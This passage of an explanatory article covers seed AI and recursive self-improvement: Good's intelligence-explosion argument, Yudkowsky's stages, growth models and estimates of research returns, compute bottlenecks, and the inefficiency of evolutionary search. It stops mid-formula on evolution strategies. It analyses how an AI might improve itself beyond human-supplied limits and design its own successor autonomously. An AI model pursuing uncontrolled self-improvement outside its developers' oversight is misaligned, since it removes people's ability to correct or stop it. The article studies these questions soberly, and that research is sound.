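# Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and the objection that evolutionary search is too inefficient

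## What is a seed AI?

A seed AI is a program built from the start to understand and improve its own design. It begins well below human intelligence. Each improvement should make it a little better at finding the next one. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. If it runs long enough and the gains do not shrink too fast, the program could become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

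A seed AI needs a way to find improvements to itself. One candidate is evolutionary search, which makes variants of a design, tests them and builds on the better ones. A common objection is that this method is far too slow and wasteful to increase intelligence, since biological evolution took billions of years to produce people. The strength of the objection depends on what proposes the variants and what tests them.

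### Good's argument of 1965

The argument that intelligent machines could design more intelligent ones is older than the term "seed AI". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

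Good's argument depends mostly on the step from "can design better machines" to "explosion", which he thought was beyond question. But his definition guarantees only that the first machine can design a better one. It doesn't specify how much better, how long each round of improvement takes, or whether the gains run out.

Good was partly answering people who saw no point in the project. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million Keyneses. He added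 that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might save the human race or make it redundant. He expected funding of no more than about a thousandth of one Keynes, and thought even that would be hard to raise before the machine existed. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Others had similar ideas at about the same time. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that programmers write something like a child's mind and then educate it. In John von Neumann's version, published in 1966, machines below a critical level of complexity build simpler machines, and the process decays. Above that level, each machine can produce more complex descendants, and the process can become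 explosive.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Good started from a machine that was already cleverer than everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was interested in how a much weaker machine might reach that level. His term "seed AI" was already in use and disputed by 1998, when a sceptic in the mailing-list thread *Re: Human AI to superhuman* asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy improvements to its own architecture. In another mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology.

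Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, printed in 2007) gives the fuller account. It defines a seed AI as one designed to understand itself, change itself and keep getting better at both. The idea comes from a contrast with the human brain. Evolution built the brain without foresight and added deliberate thought last, so the older parts fit poorly with it. Engineers could instead start with crude parts that already work together as a whole mind, then use whatever intelligence that mind has, however slight, to help improve the parts.

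Yudkowsky held that the seed AI approach yields nothing until there is some intelligence to use, so a trivial program could not improve itself into an intelligent one. He warned that recursive self-improvement follows from having a seed AI and is not a shortcut to building one. He expected a young system to work on small pieces of itself, with clear measures of performance that the programmers supply. He also laid out stages of development in which the programmers do nearly all the work at first.

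He also thought little of evolution as the main design method. He described it as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero. He accepted that directed evolution might help with self-contained subtasks where success is easy to measure, but he asked why anyone building an AI would choose an unintelligent method of design. So doubt about evolutionary search came from inside the seed AI project as well as from its critics.

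### Strong and weak self-improvement

Yudkowsky splits any process of improvement into an improver and the stock of material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the stock grows and its items reinforce one another, while the improver stays about as intelligent as before. For example, a cook's recipe notebook might fill faster every year because each new sauce suggests three more dishes, even though her brain hasn't changed. Yudkowsky's own example is human culture, which has grown at an accelerating pace on roughly constant brains because knowing some things makes it easier to learn others.

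In a strongly self-improving process, the products make the improver more intelligent. Everyday life has only weak versions of this. For example, a tired student realizes that she sleeps badly, fixes it, thinks more clearly, and then notices the next thing holding her back. Her improvement soon stops because sleep can't give her a different brain. Yudkowsky held that no known process is like the full version.

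If that is right, the history of human progress is a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. Culture grew exponentially because a powerful and constant improver worked on it from the beginning, whereas a seed AI starts with a very weak improver that changes as the AI develops. Yudkowsky concluded that a seed AI's progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later, and that we can't use the analogy with culture to determine whether either would happen.

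Yampolskiy counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it "gets better at getting better". A program can work on itself without meeting this standard. An optimising compiler, for instance, translates source code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own source code. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, the first pass might bring a 20 per cent gain, the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is no further gain. The compiler runs faster but still does the same thing. He applies the standard to hardware too, so engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met the standard.

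### Evolutionary search and gradient descent

Evolutionary search repeats a loop on a population of candidates. Variation makes altered copies, either through small random changes (mutations) or by mixing two parents. An evaluator, which can be any test or program that returns a score, gives each copy a score, called its fitness. Selection drops the worst candidates, and the survivors become the parents of the next round. Suppose the task is to find a hidden number, 7, and the evaluator returns only the squared distance from it, so lower scores are better. A starting population of 2, 5 and 10 scores 25, 4 and 9. The search drops the 2, and random changes to the other two give 6 and 12, which score 1 and 25. It keeps 5 and 6, changes them at random to 3 and 7, and the 7 scores zero. Two of the four variants, 12 and 3, were worse than their parents, but the search still used computation to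 test them.

Gradient descent uses more information than a score. It calculates the slope of the error, which is how the error would change if a parameter moved slightly, and then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In the same task, the error for a guess x is (x − 7)², and its slope is 2(x − 7). At x = 2 the slope is −10, so the error falls as x rises. If each step is a tenth of the slope, x goes from 2 to 3, then to 3.8, then to 4.44, and the error drops from 25 to 16, to 10.24, to about 6.6. Gradient descent has little advantage with a single number, and here it is slower. It is more useful for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. There may be billions of weights, and one calculation gives the slope for all of them.

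Gradient descent requires the error to change smoothly as the parameters change. Source code does not allow this, since there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a minus sign. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each program, so it can work on the program's text directly.

That ability does not make evolutionary search recursive. Yampolskiy classes genetic algorithms, a common form of evolutionary search, as weak self-improvement. They tune software against a well-understood measure of fitness, and the easy gains come first. The underlying algorithm is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable.

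### What early writers expected to build

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which its teachers would train by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. The people who took up the seed AI idea around 2000 mostly imagined readable code written for the purpose instead. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set two initial targets. The parts should first work in isolation, and then all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought that the designers had planned exactly in advance.

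Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms seemed like a poor basis for a seed AI. The reference entry on recursive self-improvement at the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, predicts that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because nobody designed them to do so. It makes the same prediction about Cyc, a huge hand-coded store of knowledge, so being hand-coded was not enough. An older wording of the seed AI entry on the sister site LessWrong named evolutionary algorithms alongside neural networks.

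The worry makes sense given the definition, because a seed AI has to understand what it rewrites. A programmer can open a well-written program and find the part that handles memory, but a trained network is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and a design produced by random variation has no designer who could explain it. Yudkowsky also complained that neural networks and evolutionary computation are stand-alone tools that people had mistaken for whole minds. Given enough computing power, one can train them on any problem where small improvements lead towards the answer, and he thought they might help support the early stages of a larger system. He preferred the example of EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb.

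Today's candidates for self-improvement run on neural networks.

### Four things people now call self-improvement

Most of those candidates are agents made of two parts, a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, and its weights do not change in ordinary use. The scaffold is the conventional code around it, which supplies instructions, tools, a memory and a working procedure, such as running the tests after every change to a program. The old worry about unreadable networks applies to the base model but hardly to the scaffold, which any programmer can read.

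Researchers and companies use "self-improvement" for at least four activities, and evidence that one of them works is not evidence for the others.

An agent can edit its own scaffold. It might write a better tool for searching files, or add a step to check its work before finishing. If the change makes it a better programmer, its next edit may also be better, which forms a kind of loop. But the same base model proposes every edit, so the agent is unlikely to find improvements that the model cannot generate.

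A model can also generate its own training data. It might write a hundred attempted solutions to a mathematics problem. A checker then throws out the wrong ones, and engineers train the model on the rest, which does change its weights. How much the model can improve this way depends heavily on the checker, because training will pass a faulty checker's errors on to the model.

A model can help design its successor by proposing changes to the architecture, writing the training code or running experiments. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, an AI system capable of designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." The successor may share little or no code with the model that designed it, so it is rather doubtful that the model is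 improving itself. Yampolskiy noticed this problem and suggested that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

The final case is a laboratory whose engineers hand over some of their coding to AI. The next model then arrives sooner and takes over a bit more of the coding. Yampolskiy considered scientists who build better AI with steadily improving software tools, and concluded that this is not really self-improvement, or is at most an indirect form of it, because the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. That judgement was easy to make in 2015, when people did nearly all the work. It gets harder to apply as they do less, and Anthropic reports that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems.

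## How could self-improvement make intelligence grow quickly?

A program can improve itself many times without its intelligence growing quickly. Growth speeds up only if each improvement makes the program better at finding others, and this gain outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding them. Yudkowsky analyzed this condition without equations in 2002. Economists have since expressed it as an equation with one crucial number, which several groups have tried to measure.

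### Yudkowsky's stages

Yudkowsky sorted self-improving programs by what they can still do once the obvious improvements run out. A program at the lowest stage has a fixed set of optimisations and can improve no further once it has applied them everywhere. An optimising compiler is at this stage, so running one on its own source code soon stops producing improvements.

In the second stage, the program searches for improvements, so extra computing power sometimes lets it find a few more. But the computing power needed grows exponentially while the gains grow linearly. Chess programs have the same problem. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times the work, and looking two moves further takes 900 times. More computing power also can't help the program find new kinds of improvement, because the search procedure fixes which kinds of change it can try.

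A program in the third stage is good enough at programming to find many possible improvements at once, though perhaps only minor ones. For example, it might find fifty ways to speed up its memory without thinking of a different kind of memory. Only its programmers' upgrades make it intelligent enough to think of one, and it usually still has minor improvements left to make when the next upgrade comes.

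In the fourth stage, some of the program's own changes make it more intelligent or more creative, so it can find improvements that it could not find before. Yudkowsky also described a step beyond this, open-ended self-improvement, in which progress would continue even if the programmers stopped working on it. He left it off his list of stages and discussed it separately because AI researchers treated the subject as close to taboo.

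He used another scale to describe how the programmers and the AI divide the work. At first, the AI's work on itself is useful mainly as a measure of progress. Later, the AI may take over a significant part of the work while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. In the last stage he listed, both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. So an AI could do much of the work on itself and still be far from improving without help.

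### The ladder question

Yudkowsky's ladder question is whether reaching one level of ability reveals enough improvements to reach the next. Whether a program gets as far as open-ended improvement depends on the answer.

Whether self-improvement makes intelligence grow quickly depends on each improvement and everything that follows from it, so measuring a single improvement isn't enough to tell. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to half of another one. A hundred improvements then lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and the total never passes 200. If each leads to 0.9 of another, the total approaches 1,000. If each leads to 1.1, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where knowing how hard one domino falls doesn't tell you whether the rest are close enough to fall too.

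Once an AI has improved one of its components, any later gain in its intelligence gives it a chance to improve that component again. Early on, these further improvements are probably small. If the AI has only worked on a few small components, the second round of improvements will be small, and there may not be a third.

A self-improving AI is least able to improve itself in the early stages of its development, so programmers have to make the early improvements. This is why Yudkowsky warns that self-improvement is not "a cheap way to achieve AI".

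He also weakened the warning a little by conceding that evolution did eventually produce general intelligence without any deliberate thought, and that "it just took a very long time". So in theory a program might not need general intelligence before its improvements start to trigger one another. He still thought that building general intelligence first was the best strategy, and he found the alternative rather disturbing because he could not see how to give human morals to a system that improves without thinking. Evolution's example does not establish whether anyone would have enough computing power to repeat the process.

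Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI was unlikely to stop at the human level. Humans are the first species on Earth intelligent enough to study intelligence, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were also at its upper limit. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that an AI would pass that level quickly. Improvements could get steadily harder to find, and the AI would then move through the human range slowly even if it never reached a limit.

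### Returns on thinking about thinking

Eleven years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the ladder question into one about investment: how much intelligence does an AI gain by using its intelligence to improve itself?

He began with a nuclear chain reaction, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago was the first man-made reactor to reach this point, in 1942, with an average of 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes.

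The level took two minutes to double because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays affect AI in a similar way. An AI can use the gains from rewriting its own code or renting more computers almost at once, but it has to wait if it needs a new chip factory. Two AIs with the same returns on their effort could therefore grow at very different speeds.

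Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand how many layers of bricks his reactor would need. Nobody understands AI that well, and Yudkowsky did not claim to know the equivalent number. He described three possibilities. The returns on self-improvement might be too small to sustain growth. They might be just large enough to keep the world economy growing at a roughly steady rate, which would rise gradually as AI took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed that view to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the gains to be spread across many contributors. The third possibility, which Yudkowsky defended, was that the returns might be large enough for a single AI to race ahead.

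### A model of the growth

Uranium atoms don't get harder to split as a reaction goes on, but ideas may well get harder to find. A model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 includes this difficulty, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let A be the level of software, which here means the amount of research labour that AI can do on a given amount of computing power. Let E be the total research effort. Then:

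growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time the software doubles.

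Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Here k collects all the constants. Better software adds research labour, which speeds growth, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which slows growth. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger, so researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β. This returns parameter is the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. "Cumulative" means added up over time, so 200 people working for a year count as twice as much input as 100 people over the same period.

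If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long if λ is 0.8.

| Time taken, in months | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 13.8 |
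| Third doubling | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| First ten doublings together | about 70 | about 242 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take just under six years in one case and about twenty in the other. In the faster case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds about 93 months, however many doublings there are. In the equation, A therefore becomes infinite after about 93 months. This assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months. If it took three, the total would be about 23 months.

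Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the model has to fail before then. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, expect r to fall below 1 as a technology approaches its physical limits, so the curve bends into an S. They illustrate the accelerating part with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm.

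AI improves AI in both columns of the table, but progress accelerates in only one. People who argue about recursive self-improvement often miss this because they mean different things by the term. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine economists who wrote a paper of the same name, attributes much of the confusion to conflicting definitions. METR assesses risks from advanced AI. Its forecasts depend on whether capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start to grow even faster.

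### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so this result is weak evidence against acceleration.

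Epoch AI also looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by reward), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. The median estimates of r were all above 1, but none significantly so. Each estimate rests on a single data point, because Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of the researchers who published relevant work in each field. Some of the data also measure the wrong thing. The model depends on how efficiently AI can run, while the image-recognition data show how efficiently engineers can train it. Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight for these reasons. It found an r of about 0.25 for the whole American economy, so software research does seem to have unusually high returns.

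Davidson and colleagues, of the research organisation Forethought, put r for AI software at around 1 and possibly slightly higher. They start with efficiency figures like Epoch AI's and raise them because better software also lets AI do new things. They cite one estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and another range from 0.5 to 2 that allows for the cost of experiments. They conclude that there is about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress. They call their paper a rough research note, and the ranges are too wide to support a much more confident conclusion.

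Ho and Whitfill, two researchers at Epoch AI, have since tried to estimate r for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first used the number of published papers as the research input, and the whole 90 per cent credible interval for r was above 1. But paper counts miss ideas that came from other fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to work on image recognition.

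Their second method used OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, and its staff at about 0.85. Over a similar period, the efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1, which means that it roughly tripled every year. Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Weighting the inputs accordingly gives:

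input growth = (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

r ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r, perhaps above 1. The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this is weak.

All of these estimates rely on a model that treats better AI as more researchers, whereas most people who talk about an intelligence explosion mean more intelligent researchers. Any number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's weak language model from 2019, would contribute very little to research. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one exceptionally intelligent AI would replace, so the true r could be higher or lower than the estimates.

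### Ideas that get harder to find

Some people doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible because the easy discoveries come first. The model already allows for this through β, so the objection amounts to the claim that β is larger than λ. Yudkowsky set out an extreme version. For many problems in computer science, a linear gain in performance takes an exponential increase in computing power. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would then gain only about log(w) units. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would gain it 3. If it adds those 3 units and puts in 1,003, it gains 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.

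Yudkowsky replied that if intelligence required exponentially more effort at each step, human evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take even ten times as long. This evidence counts against the extreme version, though he admitted that his summary was "incredibly oversimplified". It also doesn't show that r is above 1, since progress can slow a great deal without following a logarithm.

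A newer form of the objection concerns λ. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models will become central to developing the next models, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. The more agents and computing power a laboratory puts on one problem, the more the agents repeat one another's work. This is plausible, since it happens in large human teams too, but it doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. If λ were only 0.5 and β were 0.4, r would still be 1.25.

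The Jones model seems to overstate how much researchers can achieve by working in parallel. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, which implies that an enormous number of AI researchers would make enormous progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not finish their work in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Corrections for this exist, but they make r even harder to estimate. An explosion that the model allows would probably be slower than the equation suggests.

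### The computers needed for experiments

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens, and better software does not create more computers to train them on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate about whether limited computing power would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. It also mentions two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers. One projects superintelligence through recursive self-improvement by 2027, and the other by the end of the decade.

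Ho and Whitfill estimated how much the shortage could matter by assuming that research input depends on both labour and computing power, with computing power counting for two thirds. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of computers stays the same, research input then rises by only 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent. This divides r by three, so their estimate of 0.96 becomes about 0.32, and even their highest central estimate falls below 1. If research cannot progress at all without more computing power, software alone cannot cause an explosion whatever the value of r.

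The main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that algorithmic improvements have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but much less if they have to test a new method in a training run that uses as much computing power as the biggest so far.

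Very little evidence bears directly on this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Until someone runs such experiments on a sufficient scale, an r of 0.96 and an r of 0.32 are both defensible estimates from the same data.

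AI could also help make the computers. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways. In the first, AI designs better chips. They start with a historical r of about 5 for chip research, adjust it several times for factors such as the share of the work that is purely mental, and end up well above 1. In the second, robots build chip factories and more robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. They estimate a chance of about 65 per cent that the first process would accelerate by itself, and about 80 per cent that the second would.

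They then add the r values together, since a gain in one area provides labour for the others. Combining software and chip design raises the chance of acceleration to about 75 per cent, and including chip production raises it to about 90 per cent. The adjustments behind these figures are mostly educated guesses, but it seems right that including hardware makes acceleration more likely, because an AI that can add computers no longer depends on software alone. However, it has to wait for the factories, so this kind of growth could take much longer to start, even if it then accelerates.

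### Tasks that stay human

The growth model assumes that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes people ten months, and that AI learns to do nine months of that work instantly. The project still takes one month. However intelligent the AI becomes, it can't make the project more than ten times faster until it takes over some of the remaining work.

One reply is that people will hand over the remaining tasks as AI gets better at them, a trend some laboratories have begun to measure. Yudkowsky's reply was that an intelligent system looks for ways around whatever is holding it back. A company short of one input will economise on it or find a substitute, whereas the uranium in a reactor does not push out a neutron-absorbing rod. He also thought an AI could be useful before it matched people at everything. Compilers took over most low-level optimisation, even though a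 good programmer could sometimes do better on a small piece of code, because they were fast and not subject to boredom.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* finds this sort of reply overstated. The essay argues that many obstacles are structural and will remain even if model development speeds up. Laboratories want customers to adopt their systems and governments to permit them, which takes time. A laboratory can use a new model to develop the next one before any customer has seen it, so slow adoption would not necessarily delay the research itself, though it could reduce the money available for more computers. People may also choose to keep some decisions for themselves, such as which experiments to pay for or whether a model is safe enough to train further. Davidson and colleagues leave all such human limits, including regulation, out of their probabilities, and they say that the true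 chance of acceleration is lower.

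## Why is evolutionary search thought to be slow and wasteful?

If a seed AI finds its improvements by evolutionary search, it has to test many designs for each one it keeps. A wasteful search would mean a low θ, the constant in the growth equation that sets the overall pace. The objection that evolutionary search is too wasteful combines four claims, and one can apply strongly to a particular search while another hardly applies.

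### Four claims in one objection

The best-known claim is that mutations are blind. They are unrelated to why a design is failing, so most do nothing or do harm. An engineer whose program runs out of memory looks at the code that stores data, but a random mutation is just as likely to alter the code that prints the date.

Critics also say that each trial returns too little information. An engineer can read an error message to learn which line failed and why, but a trial in an evolutionary search usually returns one number, and sometimes only shows which of two candidates did better.

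Evolutionary search also has to test every candidate, including the hopeless ones, so its total computing time is the number of trials multiplied by the time each test takes. Run one at a time, 1,250 trials take about 21 minutes if each test lasts a second, and more than three years if each lasts a day. Testing a whole generation at once on many computers gives results sooner, but it takes just as much computation, and each generation still has to wait for the one before it.

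Some improvements need several changes at once. Suppose a program would run faster if it stored its data differently, but three other parts of the program read that data and would have to change too. Any one of these four changes alone would break the program, so selection would remove it. If each change independently has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given copy, all four appear together in about one copy in 100 million.

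### Bits per generation

The claim about information has a simple mathematical form. One bit is enough information to rule out half of the possibilities. Suppose a search keeps a fraction s of its candidates and copies the survivors until the population is back to its old size. Each survivor then leaves 1/s copies on average. Selection can therefore make a design at most 1/s times as common, in one generation, as it would be with mutation alone. This gives a limit:

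information per generation ≤ log₂(1/s) bits

Keeping half of the candidates supplies at most one bit of information per generation, and keeping one in eight supplies at most three. If a design depends on 100 yes-or-no choices, a random guess has a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting them all right. A search that keeps half of its candidates then needs at least 100 generations to make that design likely. Harsher selection gives limited gains, because keeping one candidate in a thousand supplies only about ten bits and requires testing a thousand candidates for each survivor.

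Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to living things in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has supplied three bits of information. He estimated that mammals get roughly one bit per generation, and stressed that this figure covers the whole gene pool, because very useful and slightly useful mutations all depend on the same limited number of deaths to spread.

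He then tried to calculate how much working DNA natural selection can protect from copying errors. A harmful mutation with a 0.01 per cent risk of death spreads to about 10,000 people before it kills someone, so even a mildly harmful mutation eventually causes one death. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, so he concluded that one bit of selection could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful bases. At two bits per base, everything that specifies a human being would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

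Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, but the results did not match. The software engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of DNA selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the error rate. At an error rate of 1 in 100 million, that would be enough to maintain the whole human genome of three billion bases. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

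The physicist David MacKay had already explained why sex makes such a difference. The limit of log₂(1/s) assumes that each child is a copy of one survivor, apart from mutations. Sexual reproduction instead mixes the genes of two survivors. Imagine 10,000 genes that each come in a good and a bad version, with the two versions equally common. Most children get about 5,000 good genes, give or take 50. If the better half of the children survive, they average about 40 more good genes than the children as a whole. Their own children get new mixtures of genes, so the number of good genes spreads out again and selection can repeat the gain. One death can also remove dozens of bad genes at once.

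MacKay found that a population of this kind gains roughly √G bits per generation, where G is the number of genes, compared with about one bit from mutation alone. With 10,000 genes, nearly all would be good after a few hundred generations, whereas the limit of one bit per generation implies at least 10,000 generations.

His result depends on each gene adding to fitness independently of the others, but real genes often interact. This assumption fits computer programs even less well. A line of code that works in one program may refer to variables that another program doesn't have, so mixing two good programs often produces a broken one. Recombination probably helps an evolutionary search most when its designs are made of parts that work independently.

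Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit on the information gained per generation. The limit is proportional to population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within the population, so a large population can in principle gain far more than one bit per generation. They also found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many genes.

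Sex also helps with improvements that need several mutations, provided that each mutation is useful by itself. Without sex, all the mutations have to arise in one line of descent, as Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) explain in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*, but sex can combine mutations that arose in different individuals. This doesn't help much with the program that needed four changes at once, since selection would remove each change before it could be combined with the others.

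### A hundred switches

How much computation a search needs also depends on its evaluator. For example, a search might have to find the one correct setting of a row of 100 on/off switches. It starts from a random setting, so about 50 switches are wrong. In each trial, it copies the current setting and flips each switch in the copy with a probability of 1 in 100. If the copy scores at least as well as the original, it replaces the original.

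Suppose first that the score is the number of correct switches. With n switches, of which k are wrong, a mutation fixes one wrong switch and leaves all the others alone with a probability of about:

(k / n) × (1 / e)

The chance that the other 99 switches stay as they are is roughly 1/e, where e is about 2.718. Finding an improvement takes about five trials when 50 switches are wrong and about 270 when only one is. Adding up the trials needed for every improvement gives roughly e × n × ln n, or about 1,250 for n = 100.

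Someone who flipped the switches one at a time, and undid every flip that lowered the score, would need only 101 trials. Blind mutation needs 1,250, about twelve times as many. The correct setting contains 100 bits of information, so blind mutation gains an average of only 0.08 bits per trial, although each decision to keep or discard a copy could supply up to one bit. Even so, a computer could run all 1,250 trials in well under a second.

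Now suppose the score is 1 for the correct setting and 0 for everything else. A wrong setting with 99 correct switches scores the same as one with none, so mutation and selection are no better than guessing. The search needs on the order of 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. At a billion trials per second, that would take 40 trillion years. A person who never tried the same setting twice would still need half as many trials on average, because each failure rules out only one setting.

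Most real problems lie somewhere in between. If the score rises only when a whole block of ten switches is correct, a search that guesses one block at a time needs about 1,000 trials per block, or 10,000 altogether. Finding the same 100 unknown switches can therefore take 1,250, 10,000 or 10^30 trials, depending on how informative the evaluator is. This matters far more than the factor of twelve from blind mutation.

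People who run evolutionary searches can often save more computation by improving the test than by improving the mutations. For example, they might count how many of 200 tests a program passes instead of checking only whether it passes all of them. This partial credit can mislead, though. If the right answer is "no" in 190 of the tests, a program that always answers "no" scores 190 and may be a bad starting point for one that passes them all.

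### Gradients and random directions

Gradient descent avoids much of this waste when the error changes smoothly. Calculating the slope of the error for every weight takes about as much computation as running the network three times. In a network with seven billion weights, measuring these slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take about seven billion runs.

A search can nudge all the weights at once in a random direction, but the change in the score gives the slope only in that direction. When there are many weights, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the direction of steepest improvement. With d weights, a random step of length 1 moves on average about 1/√d in the useful direction. That is about a tenth of the step for 100 weights and about 1/84,000 of it for seven billion. The rest of the step is irrelevant movement. Averaging over many random directions cancels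 the irrelevant movement, but the number of trials needed for an accurate estimate of the gradient grows in proportion to d.

Evolutionary search seemed hopeless for large language models because they have so many weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the work needed to explore the weights directly grew with the square of their number. Earlier researchers had mostly used such methods on networks with a few million weights or fewer.

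### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu's team used evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search for long lists of numbers. The method makes N copies of a network, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies. Modern versions don't simply keep the best one. They move the original towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below it:

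new weights = old weights + (α / N) × sum of (Z × noise)

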